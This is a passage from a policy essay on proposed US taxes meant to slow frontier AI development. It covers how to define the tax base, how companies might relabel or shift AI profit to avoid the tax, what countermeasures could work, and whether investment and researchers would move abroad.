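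The label "AI-powered" is the weakest of the five. Federal law already defines AI, roughly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people set. That definition would cover spam filters, credit scores and most of what a search engine does. The official record of the Casar–Jacobs bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), cites the section of the US code that contains it.

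A law could instead rely on companies' own descriptions of their products, but companies would then presumably stop using the word "AI." Suppose a payroll program that earns $50 million adds a chatbot to answer customers' questions. If the whole program then counted as AI, its maker would keep $5 million instead of $39.5 million. The maker would remove the chatbot, which would barely affect frontier developers.

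### Can officials count tokens?

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, doubts that anyone can define a token or a robot precisely enough to tax it. "If you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble", he told Bloomberg Government (*Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, 2026). But AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers, according to an opinion piece in The American Prospect that Casar's office republished.

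AI developers split text into tokens in different ways, so the same page might be 500 tokens for one company's model and 700 for another's. A flat charge per token would favour whichever company used longer tokens. Tom Steyer proposed a charge of this kind, a fraction of a cent per unit of data, while running for governor of California. Taxing the value of the tokens avoids this problem, because a customer who pays $10 for a job has bought $10 worth of tokens, however many it took.

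The Casar–Jacobs bill bases its tax on value. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an online summary of the bill, describes a 2% charge on the market value of the tokens a company processes and an alternative 3% charge on sales of AI services and some dealings with affiliates. The company pays whichever is larger, so the token charge would matter only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the amount subject to the 3% charge. That might happen to a developer that provided a lot of free use.

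The same might happen to a company that ran thousands of AI agents on its own research, but only if the agents' tokens count. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes the tax base as the tokens companies sell, which would leave out internal research. For a tax meant to slow development, whether internal use counts may be the most important detail in the definition.

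Tokens that a firm generates only for its own use have no market price. A trading firm could estimate one by comparing its private model with public models, but it presumably built its own because the public ones were not good enough. A model that forecasts asset prices also may not produce text.

For open-weight models, Casar's bill would tax the company that deploys the model if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. An official would have to decide, for example, whether a hospital had used AI to cut its workforce costs if it used a model to write up patients' notes and then did not replace two clerks who retired. A wrong decision would be a nuisance at a tax rate of 2% of the value of the tokens.

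### Can officials count computing power?

Computing power is better documented than tokens, because data centres have electricity meters and large invoices. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed a charge of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity, as Thomson Reuters reported. She expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours. All American data centres together used about that much in 2023, so her estimate evidently includes the servers that store email and stream films.

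Measuring the AI part alone is much harder. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity behind ordinary search results counts as AI-related, since companies use data from people's searches to train models.

Sanders's bill defines AI data centres partly by their hardware. A site counts if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts per server rack or uses liquid cooling. Under this definition, a large liquid-cooled bitcoin mine is an AI data centre even if it has never run an AI model.

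Senator Wyden proposes taxing almost all large data centres, with some exceptions. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would charge operators a low single-digit percentage of their gross receipts. It would exempt internet infrastructure, small local operators that don't serve the largest cloud companies, and companies' own IT departments. An IT department would be exempt only if it is small, belongs directly to the business and serves its staff, and the business doesn't sell AI or cloud services. A trading firm's chips might be exempt, depending on what "small" means and whether an automated trading model counts as serving staff.

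The Wyden proposal also has a rule for companies that use their own computing power and so bill no one for it. Officials would total the yearly cost of running the data centre, including part of the cost of its buildings and equipment, and add a profit markup typical of the technology industry. The operator would pay tax on this figure or on its actual receipts, whichever was higher. The staff suggest applying the rule to operators with more than $25 billion of data centre assets, and to data centres that do most of their work for a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services.

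The rule would work much less well at 90%. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion a year to run and the tax is 3% of receipts. The bill is $34.5 million with a markup of 15% and $37.5 million with a markup of 25%, a difference of less than a tenth. If the government instead took 90% of the presumed profit, the bill would be $135 million with the lower markup and $225 million with the higher one, so officials would in effect set the tax bill by choosing the markup.

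### Developers above a threshold

Safety laws already identify the most powerful models by how much computing was used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as the governor and legislature agreed to amend it, closely follows California's law. A federal proposal also distinguishes large frontier developers from the rest, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office.

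| Law or proposal | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill (S. 4825) | Companies with more than $200 million of receipts from AI data centres, AI hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | Went to committee in June 2026 |
| Casar–Jacobs bill (H.R. 10044) | Companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, with some research and nonprofit uses excluded | Went to two committees in August 2026 |
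| Wyden proposal | Operators of US data centres, with exceptions | Draft text published in October 2026 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Law since 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |

None of the three American tax proposals is close to becoming law. Roll Call (2026) judged that Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and both numbered bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) announced Wyden's draft, which goes further than the August proposal by naming research and development credits among the tax breaks that data centres would lose.

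Thresholds suit a tax on the frontier race better than the other bases do because few companies build models this large. But a company can now perform 10²⁵ operations for about $14 million. This assumes that it rents chips at $2 an hour and that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, so the run takes about 7 million chip-hours. A large trading firm could easily afford that, though reaching California's threshold would cost ten times as much. Sanders's bill would have the Treasury adjust the threshold every year as training methods improve.

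Read literally, Sanders's bill could count all of a trading firm's trading receipts as AI receipts if the firm trained one large model to help it trade. Developing a model above the threshold is enough to count as an "AI service", and the bill counts the receipts of any business engaged in activities "related to" such services.

Some vagueness is tolerable in the safety laws because less money depends on whether a model is covered. The EU lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and California's fines stop at $1 million per violation. If the same threshold determined who owed a 90% tax, companies near it would hire lawyers to dispute whether the tax applied to them.

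A tax on training could also fall on companies that only adapt other developers' models. Faivre and Cen note that almost all companies that build on a developer's model train it further for their own purposes. If the law taxed all training, these companies might use the models without further training, which would make their products worse without slowing frontier development much. Taxing only training above a high compute threshold would spare most of them.

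### How much of a search company's profit comes from AI?

A threshold identifies which company to tax, but not how much of its profit comes from AI. This hardly matters for OpenAI, since nearly everything it sells is AI, but it matters a great deal for Alphabet. Google has long used machine learning to rank search results and adverts, and more recently it has put AI-written answers above the results.

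Suppose a search company makes $29 billion in a quarter, roughly what Alphabet made outside its cloud business. It would make $26 billion without its AI-written answers and other generative features, and $9 billion without any machine learning at all. It spends $40 billion on running the business, of which $10 billion goes on AI. All of these figures except the $29 billion are invented. They support at least five answers:

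| Method | Profit from AI | Tax from a 2% surcharge | Extra tax at 90% instead of 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 15% markup on AI costs | $1.5 billion | $0.03 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Profit lost without generative AI | $3 billion | $0.06 billion | $2.1 billion |
| AI's share of costs | $7.3 billion | $0.15 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Average contribution of machine learning | $10 billion | $0.2 billion | $6.9 billion |
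| Profit lost without any machine learning | $20 billion | $0.4 billion | $13.8 billion |

The choice of method is worth at most $370 million a quarter to the company at a 2% tax rate, and nearly $13 billion at 90%.

The answers differ so much because the models and the rest of the search business depend on each other. The company would lose $20 billion of profit without the models, and all $29 billion without its users and advertisers, because the models would then earn nothing. These losses add up to $49 billion, but there is only $29 billion of profit to divide.

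Economists often divide such a total using the Shapley value, which averages what each part adds when it is counted first and when it is counted last. The models add nothing if counted first and $20 billion if counted last, so their share is $10 billion. The rest of the business adds $9 billion or $29 billion, so its share is $19 billion, and the two shares add up to $29 billion. The method is reasonable, but it requires an estimate of what a modern search engine would earn without machine learning, and no such company exists for comparison.

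A legislature could use a formula to decide how much of a company's profit to attribute to AI, rather than try to measure the true amount. American states already use formulas to divide a company's profit among themselves, often based on where it makes its sales. A formula based on AI's share of costs would use figures from the company's accounts, but it would also give the company a reason to label its AI spending as something else.

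This formula would also take away most of the tax relief that makes research cheap for profitable companies, which would be useful to anyone who wanted to slow the race. Suppose the search company spends another $1 billion on training and earns nothing from it that quarter. Its profit falls, but AI's share of its costs rises from 25% to nearly 27%, so a larger share of the remaining profit is taxed at 90%. The company saves only $29 million in tax, compared with $210 million under an ordinary 21% tax.

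Sanders's bill avoids the calculation by breaking companies up. A company above the $200 million threshold would have 90 days to separate its AI business from everything else, with no shared directors, joint ventures or cross-ownership. Google would presumably have to sell its stake in Anthropic. A search company would have to buy its AI from an independent supplier, and the price it paid would be better evidence of the AI's value than an official's estimate.

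The price would still depend on bargaining, and 90 days is very little time. AT&T took about two years to separate its local telephone companies after agreeing to do so in 1982. Officials would also need a definition of AI again, to decide which side of the split each ranking model and data centre belonged on.

### Payment in shares

More broadly, Holtz-Eakin thinks AI needs no tax of its own, because governments can already tax the income it produces and the spending that follows. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, replied in the same Bloomberg article that the corporate income tax already fails with large multinational companies. He proposes that AI companies pay their taxes in stock, an idea he developed with legal scholar Sarah Polcz.

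Collecting the tax in shares removes much of the measurement problem, because the government can take half of a company's shares without calculating its profit or even its value. The government also receives something from a developer that is losing money, which a profits tax can't do. But someone still has to decide which companies owe the tax, and half of Alphabet's shares would include a half stake in its search business, so Sanders's bill needs to separate AI businesses first.

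Leddy reported that Sanders called his tax "one-time", but the bill would also tax every later issue of shares, including shares for employees. Suppose the government already owns half of a developer worth $100 billion, and the developer raises another $10 billion. The Treasury must receive as many new shares as the investors do, so each gets $10 billion worth. The company is now worth $110 billion, which leaves $90 billion for the shares that existed before. Private owners hold half of those, so raising $10 billion has cost them $5 billion. The bill would make raising money considerably more expensive for a developer, even after the first payment.

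Owning half of every large developer might also let the government slow them directly. The commission managing the shares would have to promote public safety, among other goals, and could put representatives on each board. But the bill forbids it to use its votes to coordinate how the companies compete. This would probably prevent it from telling all of them to slow down together, which the contest models suggest would work best.

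Holtz-Eakin's organisation, the American Action Forum, objects that government directors would have perverse incentives and would slow innovation. Supporters of a slower race would welcome slower innovation, but consumers would also lose some harmless new products.

### Taxing the AI system itself

Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, would go further and tax the AI system itself. Ramzanali includes "AI personhood" among his 34 options, and scholars considered a similar idea for robots before the current AI boom. Corporations are a precedent, since they aren't people either but own property and file tax returns.

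An AI system currently has no income of its own, because whatever it earns belongs to the company that runs it. To tax the system, the law would have to treat part of the company's revenue as the system's income. For the search company, that means choosing again between $1.5 billion and $20 billion.

Officials would also have to decide what counts as one taxpayer when a single model runs as thousands of copies and its developer replaces it every few months. Under a flat 90% tax, the count would not change the total tax. But if each system could earn its first $1 million free of the tax, a developer with a thousand copies could claim each one as a taxpayer and exempt up to $1 billion.

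For now, a tax on an AI system would come out of its owner's profit, just like a tax on the owner. It would reach additional income only if AI systems began to run businesses and keep the proceeds without a human or corporate owner.

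## How could companies relabel their way out of the tax?

Companies will try to reduce how much of their income counts as AI income, however carefully the law defines it. Reclassification means changing the label, legal form or timing of income so that the tax doesn't apply, while the engineers do the same work. Profit shifting does this across borders by booking profit in a low-tax country without moving the work that earned it. Both reduce government revenue, but they weaken the tax's power to slow AI development only to the extent that owners keep more of what AI work earns.

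### Raising the internal bill for computing

Suppose a technology group's AI unit earns $10 billion a year before paying for computing, which it buys from a sister cloud company at a price the group chooses. Raising that price from $6 billion to $9 billion cuts the AI unit's profit, which is taxed at 90%, from $4 billion to $1 billion. The other $3 billion becomes cloud profit, taxed at 21%. In the table, the cloud company is assumed to spend $5 billion supplying the computing.

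| $ billion | Charge of 6 | Charge of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| AI profit | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Tax on AI profit at 90% | 3.60 | 0.90 |
| Cloud profit | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Tax on cloud profit at 21% | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Total tax | 3.81 | 1.74 |
| Owners keep | 1.19 | 3.26 |

The group saves $2.7 billion in AI tax and pays $630 million more in ordinary tax, so it gains $2.07 billion without moving any chips.

How far this revives the race depends on how the group sets the charge. If it adds a fixed $3 billion to the bill every year, the owners are richer, but they still keep only 10 cents of each extra dollar that a better model earns. If it sets the charge at 90% of the AI unit's earnings, they keep 72 cents of that dollar, close to the 79 cents they would keep without the special tax. Even the fixed addition may affect whether a company enters the business, since only a group with a large AI unit can use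 it.

### Lost revenue and lost braking power

The next table shows what happens when companies relabel part of each dollar of AI profit as ordinary income. It starts from an industry that would make $10 billion under a 21% tax, and uses the elasticity of 0.5 that seemed a reasonable starting point for investment. The calculations assume that profit rises and falls with activity and that relabelling costs nothing.

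| Share of AI profit relabelled | Owners keep, per dollar | AI activity that remains | Total tax raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 cents | 36% | $3.2 billion |
| A quarter | 27 cents | 59% | $4.3 billion |
| Half | 45 cents | 75% | $4.2 billion |
| Three quarters | 62 cents | 88% | $3.4 billion |
| All | 79 cents | 100% | $2.1 billion |

Some relabelling increases revenue here because more of the industry survives to pay tax. But the first quarter weakens the slowing effect the most. Officials who judged the tax by its revenue could think it was working well while it lost much of its power to slow the race.

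Relabelling can also cost the government a lot of revenue while adding little to what owners keep. If a scheme costs a company 60 cents in fees and inconvenience for each dollar it relabels, and the company can't deduct them, its owners keep 19 cents instead of 10. The government loses 69 cents of tax, and the owners gain only 9. Enforcement that makes relabelling expensive can therefore preserve most of the slowing effect even if it recovers little money. At these rates, though, relabelling a dollar is worthwhile for a company as long as it costs less than 69 cents.

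### Other labels, owners and dates

Companies that sell AI with other products can reduce their tax by assigning more of the price to the other products. If a customer pays $100 for model access and data storage, cutting the model's share of the invoice from $80 to $20 saves the seller $41 of tax. Officials usually rely on the buyer and seller having opposite interests, but this customer pays the same total either way and has no reason to object.

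A company can reduce its tax by splitting up when the law exempts small profits. If the first $1 billion is exempt from the special rate, a developer with $10 billion of profit could save $6.2 billion a year by dividing itself into ten companies. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* favours higher tax rates for the most profitable companies but accepts that they would encourage splitting. Lawmakers can prevent simple splits by treating companies under common control as one.

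Salaries are harder to deal with because they are a genuine business expense. Paying a founder an extra $100 million reduces shareholders' after-tax profit by only $10 million, and the founder keeps about $63 million after federal income tax at the top rate of 37%. American law stops listed companies from deducting more than $1 million a year for each of their top executives, but that limit doesn't apply to most researchers. High pay therefore restores the reward for people who work at the company, but outside investors still get only 10 cents on the dollar, so the tax would still affect a developer that needs their money.

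Debt can help outsiders as well. A parent company might fund its AI unit with a $20 billion loan at 8% interest instead of buying shares. The unit would deduct $1.6 billion in interest a year from profits taxed at 90%, the parent would pay 21% tax on that interest, and the group would save $1.1 billion a year. Dutch companies responded to their wartime profits tax in much the same way. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (2026), Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel call for sharp limits on interest deductions. But an ordinary loan pays a fixed return, so it can't replace the small chance of an enormous gain that attracts people to a race. A loan whose interest rose with profit could offer that chance, so tax offices often treat such loans as shares.

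A company that expects the tax to end can also delay its income, for example by selling access cheaply now in return for payments due later. A dollar of profit postponed for five years, until the rate returned to 21%, would be worth 49 cents after tax today to an owner who discounts the future at 10% a year. Keeping profit inside the company to raise the share price does not avoid the tax, because the share price depends on after-tax profit.

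### How much do companies relabel?

The best measurement comes from China, which taxes certified high-tech companies at 15% instead of 25%. To qualify, a company must spend at least 3%, 4% or 6% of its sales on research, depending on its size. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011 and found large clusters of companies reporting just enough research spending to qualify.

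Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, so companies could reach the threshold for the tax break by relabelling office costs as research. Other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at the threshold, by 0.8% of sales in large companies, or about a quarter of the research they needed to report. Chen and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research on average. The share ranged from about 4% at companies that relabelled little to 42% at those that relabelled a lot. The tax break also increased real research, by 16% at the median company that responded to it.

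In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a bigger tax break led to more relabelling. With the threshold at 6% of sales, cutting the special rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points. An AI tax would create a gap of 69 points between two kinds of income, far larger than any they studied. But the model suggests that a company can easily overstate its research a little, and that doing so gets much harder as the overstatement grows. They also found no sign that companies falsified their sales figures, a fraud that invoices held by other businesses would have helped to expose.

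Companies drop the research label just as readily when it raises their taxes. From 2022 to 2024, American law made companies spread deductions for research over several years, and the tax consultancy Swanson Reed writes that taxpayers tried to reclassify research as ordinary business expenses. Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025) explains that Congress has since restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States. A 90% tax on AI would push companies to avoid the AI label too, and the people relabeling the work would know far more about it than the auditors.

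A company can book more of its profit in a low-tax country by selling goods cheaply to its own affiliate there. *Transfer Pricing by U.S.-Based Multinational Firms* (Bernard, Jensen and Schott, 2006) compared what American exporters charged their affiliates with what they charged unrelated customers, matching prices by company, product, destination, type of transport and month. Affiliates paid substantially less. The gap was wider for goods going to countries with low corporate taxes, and wider for distinctive products than for commodities.

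Crude oil has a well-known price, and companies seem to have had little room to manipulate it. *Multinational Corporations, Transfer Prices, and Taxes* (Bernard and Weiner, 1990) found that differences between internal and market prices shifted revenue worth at most 2% of the value of the oil that multinationals imported each year. Tax rates did not explain the differences well.

Rented computing is somewhere in between. Cloud companies sell chip time to outsiders, so an official could compare what Google charges its own AI unit with what it charges Anthropic. The 50% increase in the example above would be hard to defend. Priority access, custom chips and guaranteed future capacity leave more room for argument, and the right to use a frontier model has no close equivalent on the market.

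Facebook's long dispute with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) shows how far apart two valuations can be. Facebook's Irish subsidiary had to pay the American company for technology, marketing assets and rights to its user community. Facebook valued the main payment at $6.3 billion and the IRS valued it at $19.945 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court*. If tax rates differed by 69 percentage points, the gap between those valuations would change the tax owed by $9.4 billion.

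In May 2025 the US Tax Court accepted the IRS's method in its dispute with Facebook but rejected some of its inputs (EY, 2025). By August the two sides' figures were $7.79 billion and $8.24 billion, and Bloomberg Tax's *Facebook, IRS Remain at Loggerheads in Transfer Pricing Dispute* (2025) described the case as 15 years old. The court had narrowed the gap by more than 95%, but a similar ruling on AI profit might take so long that the race would already be over. Facebook's parent, Meta, is also contesting another $15.95 billion of tax and penalties, according to TaxProf Blog's *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court* (2025). That case was still running in May 2026.

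### Booking profit abroad

A developer could also sell the rights to its models to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then pay royalties to use them. The researchers and data centres would stay where they were.

In *The Missing Profits of Nations*, Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022) estimated how much profit multinationals of all kinds move to tax havens by comparing foreign-owned companies with local ones in the same country. Foreign companies in Ireland reported about $8 of profit for each dollar of wages, while local companies across the havens reported 30 to 40 cents. Differences in equipment, industry and research explained little of the gap, so the economists treated most of the excess as profit earned elsewhere. They estimated that in 2015 multinationals shifted 36% of the profit they made outside their home countries, and that American companies shifted more than half of theirs.

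*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, an update by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, estimates that companies shift $1,038 billion worldwide, or 34% of foreign profit. The American share fell from over 50% in 2018 to 41% in 2023, after the United States cut its corporate tax rate and introduced rules against shifting. In Britain, which raised its rate, the estimated loss from shifting grew from 18% to 23% of corporate tax revenue. These are only correlations, but they suggest that companies shift more profit when the gap between tax rates is wider.

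Critics think some estimates of profit shifting are much too high. If an American company owns a Dutch holding company that owns a German factory, the factory's profit appears in both Germany and the Netherlands in one widely used set of US statistics. Blouin and Robinson (2020), in *Double counting accounting*, found that two thirds of the foreign profit in those statistics for 2016 appeared in at least two countries. Correcting for this reduced another economist's estimate of the US loss to profit shifting in 2012 from 30–45% of corporate tax revenue to 4–8%.

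That correction can't simply be applied to the 36%, because Tørsløv and colleagues worked mainly from national accounts and statistics on foreign-owned companies, which Gidron and colleagues say do not double count. The Tax Foundation raised a different objection to an early version of the study. European countries lost an average of 12.2% of their corporate tax through profit shifting, but only 3% to havens outside the European Union, so the Tax Foundation interpreted the shifting as mostly tax competition between developed countries. This distinction matters little for an American AI tax, because the United States would lose the same taxable profit whether companies shifted it to Dublin or Bermuda.

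Blouin and Robinson don't dispute that companies shift profit. They cite a consensus estimate that when a country cuts its tax rate by ten percentage points, companies report about 8% more profit there. The same response to a rise from 21% to 90% would remove between 42% and 55% of reported profit, depending on how one extrapolates. If companies shifted about half of every AI dollar out of the tax's reach this way, roughly three quarters of AI activity would survive, compared with 36% if they shifted none. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the estimate comes from much smaller tax differences.

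### What the global minimum tax does

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, brokered a minimum tax that took effect in many countries in 2024. It requires multinational groups with annual revenue of €750 million or more to pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. If a group pays less, the country where it booked the profit can collect the difference. If that country doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group does business can.

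Under a deal announced on 5 January 2026, American groups can opt out of the last two charges for years from 2026 onwards, but they still owe any top-up that the country where they book the profit collects for itself. The United States was the only country that qualified as of that month, according to EY (2026). A country that exempts only American groups from its local top-up risks losing the top-up's recognised status, according to Skadden (2026). The FACT Coalition, which campaigns against corporate tax avoidance, complains that the qualifying criteria simply copy existing American policy and make it an alternative minimum.

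Even the full version would do little to protect a 90% tax. In the computing example, moving $3 billion to a country with no tax would save the group $2.7 billion. A 15% minimum would take back $450 million of that, or a sixth. The group would still save more than by moving the profit to its American cloud company. The OECD rules also would not affect profit relabelled at home, because the 21% tax on cloud income already exceeds the minimum.

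The tax nevertheless raised an extra €79–109 billion in 2024, according to OECD estimates cited in the Chinese news report *全球最低税首年增收超千亿美元 未影响就业与投资* (中财网, 2026). The OECD compared companies just above and just below the revenue threshold and found no clear fall in investment or employment. So governments can collect more from multinationals without slowing them down, at least at 15%. That is desirable for most taxes, but a tax meant to slow the AI race has to slow companies down.

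### Which countermeasures would work?

Group-wide accounts deal with the internal computing bill most directly, because a sale between two parts of a group cancels out. The AI unit's income is $10 billion and the computing cost the group $5 billion, so the AI profit is $5 billion, whatever price the group put on the invoice. Officials would still have to divide shared costs, such as a data centre that serves both the AI unit and outside customers.

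These accounts would not cover deals between partners such as Google and Anthropic, because Google doesn't control Anthropic. If Anthropic's profit faced a 90% tax and Google's cloud profit did not, Google could charge Anthropic more for computing and return part of the gain by overpaying for new Anthropic shares. Anthropic's other shareholders would want a share of the savings, which makes this harder to arrange than an internal transfer, but the tax saved would be large enough to divide.

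A government could ignore where a multinational group books its profit and tax a share of its worldwide profit, based on where its customers are. Gidron and colleagues think such a formula might make profit shifting more difficult, depending on its details. But it also limits how much of the group's profit one country can tax. According to Windfall Trust, Google pays over 80% of its corporate tax in the United States but makes less than half of its sales there. An American AI tax could therefore cover less of Google's profit under a sales formula than under current rules.

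A government trying to slow its own developers would do better to tax their worldwide AI profit. It could apply the 90% rate wherever the profit appeared and give credit for tax paid abroad. Wamhoff and colleagues support American bills that would partly do this by taxing lightly taxed offshore profit more heavily, though at rates far below 90%. Taxing worldwide profit removes the gain from shifting it abroad on paper, but it gives companies a reason to move their headquarters or their work.

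General anti-abuse rules let officials disregard transactions whose only real purpose is to save tax. These rules would probably catch the ten-way split and some of the loans. They are weaker against an inflated computing bill, because the cloud company did supply the computing and only the price is in dispute. Gidron and colleagues report that tighter enforcement of internal prices seems mainly to have created more work for tax professionals.

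Chen and colleagues argue that China made relabelling harder by concentrating its audits on companies that applied for the tax break. An AI tax would apply to only a handful of frontier developers, so a government could go further and keep auditors at each one all year.

Those auditors should check computing use as well as invoices. Data centre operators already record which customers use which machines. If an AI unit used 3 billion chip-hours and outsiders paid $2 per chip-hour for similar service, a reasonable bill would be $6 billion, so a $9 billion bill would need explaining. The records could also help distinguish relabelling from a real slowdown, which can't be done from reported profit alone.

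## Would investment and researchers move abroad?

A company that could not relabel its AI profit or book it in Ireland could still move the work itself to another country, or build the next part of the business there. Blocking those two options makes relocation more tempting. As Bares, Devereux and colleagues (2026) explain in *The impact of the global minimum tax on incentives for business location*, profit shifting lowers the tax a company actually pays in a high-tax country, which makes that country a better place to invest. A government that enforced an 80% tax perfectly would lose this advantage.

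"Moving abroad" can mean at least five things, which differ greatly in speed and cost. The times below are rough judgements:

| What moves | How long it takes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | A few months to two years | Tax on the company's gains, and a fight with the home government |
| New investment | Weeks to redirect the money | Little, if another country has a good site |
| Data centres | Two to five years for a large new site | Billions of dollars, a new power supply and export licences for chips |
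| Researchers | Months for one person, years for a whole laboratory | Visas, family upheaval and lost colleagues |
| Leadership of the race | Several years, if it happens at all | Most of the above |

Moving a company's legal seat abroad affects tax revenue but hardly affects the race, because the same engineers keep working in the same place. American law also makes such a move difficult. If an American company merges into a foreign one and its old shareholders own 80% or more of the combined company, the United States generally continues to tax it as American. New investment is most likely to move first, because it doesn't require anyone to relocate.

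### Why the average rate matters most

A developer usually has to choose one country for its next laboratory. Devereux and Griffith show in *Evaluating tax policy for location decisions* that this kind of choice depends on the effective average tax rate, roughly the share of a project's total value that goes in tax.

A company choosing between two countries compares x(1 − a) with y(1 − b), where x and y are the project's pre-tax values in each country and a and b are the average tax rates. Suppose a laboratory would earn $10 billion in the United States but only $8 billion abroad, where power is less reliable and good staff are scarcer. At rates of 21% and 15%, the owners would keep $7.9 billion at home and $6.8 billion abroad, so they would stay. A flat 80% tax at home would leave them $2 billion, and they would then prefer any foreign site worth more than about $2.4 billion before tax.

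In this example, relocation would undo most of the slowing effect. The owners would keep $6.8 billion instead of $7.9 billion, and with an elasticity of 0.5, about 93% of the activity would continue.

An exemption makes leaving less attractive. Under the excess-profits tax in the opening example, with the first $6 billion taxed at 21% and the rest at 80%, the owners would keep $5.5 billion at home. They would still do better at the $8 billion site abroad, but not at one worth $6 billion. Fudenberg and Koh's model also supports a fixed exemption, but on the grounds that it makes companies more cautious about a catastrophe.

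The exemption does least to keep the most profitable developers from moving abroad. ETPF (2015), a set of teaching slides, notes that the effective average rate approaches the headline rate when a project is very profitable. With the same $6 billion band, a developer making $100 billion would pay an average of 76%. Investors counting on profits of that size would see little difference between 76% and a flat 80%.

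### How much investment would leave?

*FDI and Taxation* (Feld and Heckemeyer, 2011) combined 704 estimates of how foreign investment responds to tax. In the median estimate, raising the tax rate by one percentage point reduced foreign investment by about 2.5%. Feld and Heckemeyer found publication bias, so the true effect may well be smaller. Studies of national totals found larger responses than studies of individual firms.

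If every point between 21% and 80% had that proportional effect, 23% of foreign investment would remain. An earlier study by Devereux and Griffith, which ETPF summarises, looked at where multinationals set up new subsidiaries and also estimated an effect of about 2.5% per point, but with a confidence interval from 0.6% to 4.4%. Over 59 points, that interval implies that between 7% and 70% of investment would remain, which is too wide a range to be much use in setting a tax rate.

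These studies also concern companies that invest outside their home country and so have already shown they are willing to go elsewhere. American developers have most of their staff and suppliers in the United States, so they should respond less at first. A new developer with twenty employees and no data centre is more like the multinationals in the studies, and might set up in another country from the start.

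### Would the researchers go?

The best evidence on researchers comes from *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2015), which uses patent records to track inventors' moves among eight rich countries from 1977 to 2000. It focuses mainly on "superstars", the 1% of inventors whose patents were cited most. The average superstar had 1,019 lifetime citations, compared with 11 for the median inventor.

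A country that raises its top tax rate may also be changing other things that drive inventors away. To isolate the effect of tax, "Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors" compares superstar inventors with slightly less successful ones in the same country and year, who faced the same economy but were less likely to earn enough to pay the top rate. When the share of income kept after tax fell by 1%, the number of foreign superstars in a country fell by about 1%, while the number of home-grown superstars fell by only 0.03%.

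The gap between 1 and 0.03 is large, and studies of other groups also found large gaps. In *Taxation and Migration*, Kleven, Landais and colleagues (2020) list elasticities of 1 for foreign footballers in Europe and 0.15 for domestic ones, and of 1.6 for foreign top earners in Denmark and 0.02 for domestic ones. They add that small places are easier to leave than large ones, and that most of the large responses were found in small countries, Swiss cantons or American states. But the number of foreign superstar inventors in the United States grew very strongly after the country cut its top income tax rate in 1986, which suggests that a country's size protects it only partly.

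A tax on AI profit would reduce the value of researchers' shares but not their salaries, which employers could still deduct. By the earlier arithmetic, an 80% tax would cut the value of a developer's shares by about three quarters. A researcher who took half her pay in shares would lose 37% of her income if her employer did not make up the difference. Under the two elasticities, 37% of foreign researchers and just over 1% of American ones would then leave.

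Immigrants make up about a quarter of American workers in innovation and entrepreneurship, according to research that Akcigit and colleagues cite. If the share were the same at AI developers, they would lose about a tenth of their researchers. If half were immigrants, which seems possible at a frontier developer, the loss would be a fifth. These estimates assume that researchers could find well-paid jobs abroad, but there are few frontier laboratories outside the United States. Other governments could use tax breaks to make moving more attractive. By 2020 eight European countries had special tax breaks for well-paid foreigners, including a flat rate of 20% for ten years in Portugal.

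The inventor study also found that inventors respond less to a country's tax rate when their employer does much of its research there. That should keep researchers in the country as long as their laboratories stay. But if one large developer moved its main laboratory abroad because of the tax, many researchers who would never have left on their own could go with it.

### California's billionaires

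California's 2026 vote on Proposition 40 was a chance to see how technology founders react to a heavy tax. The measure would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of people with more than $1 billion who lived in the state on 1 January 2026.

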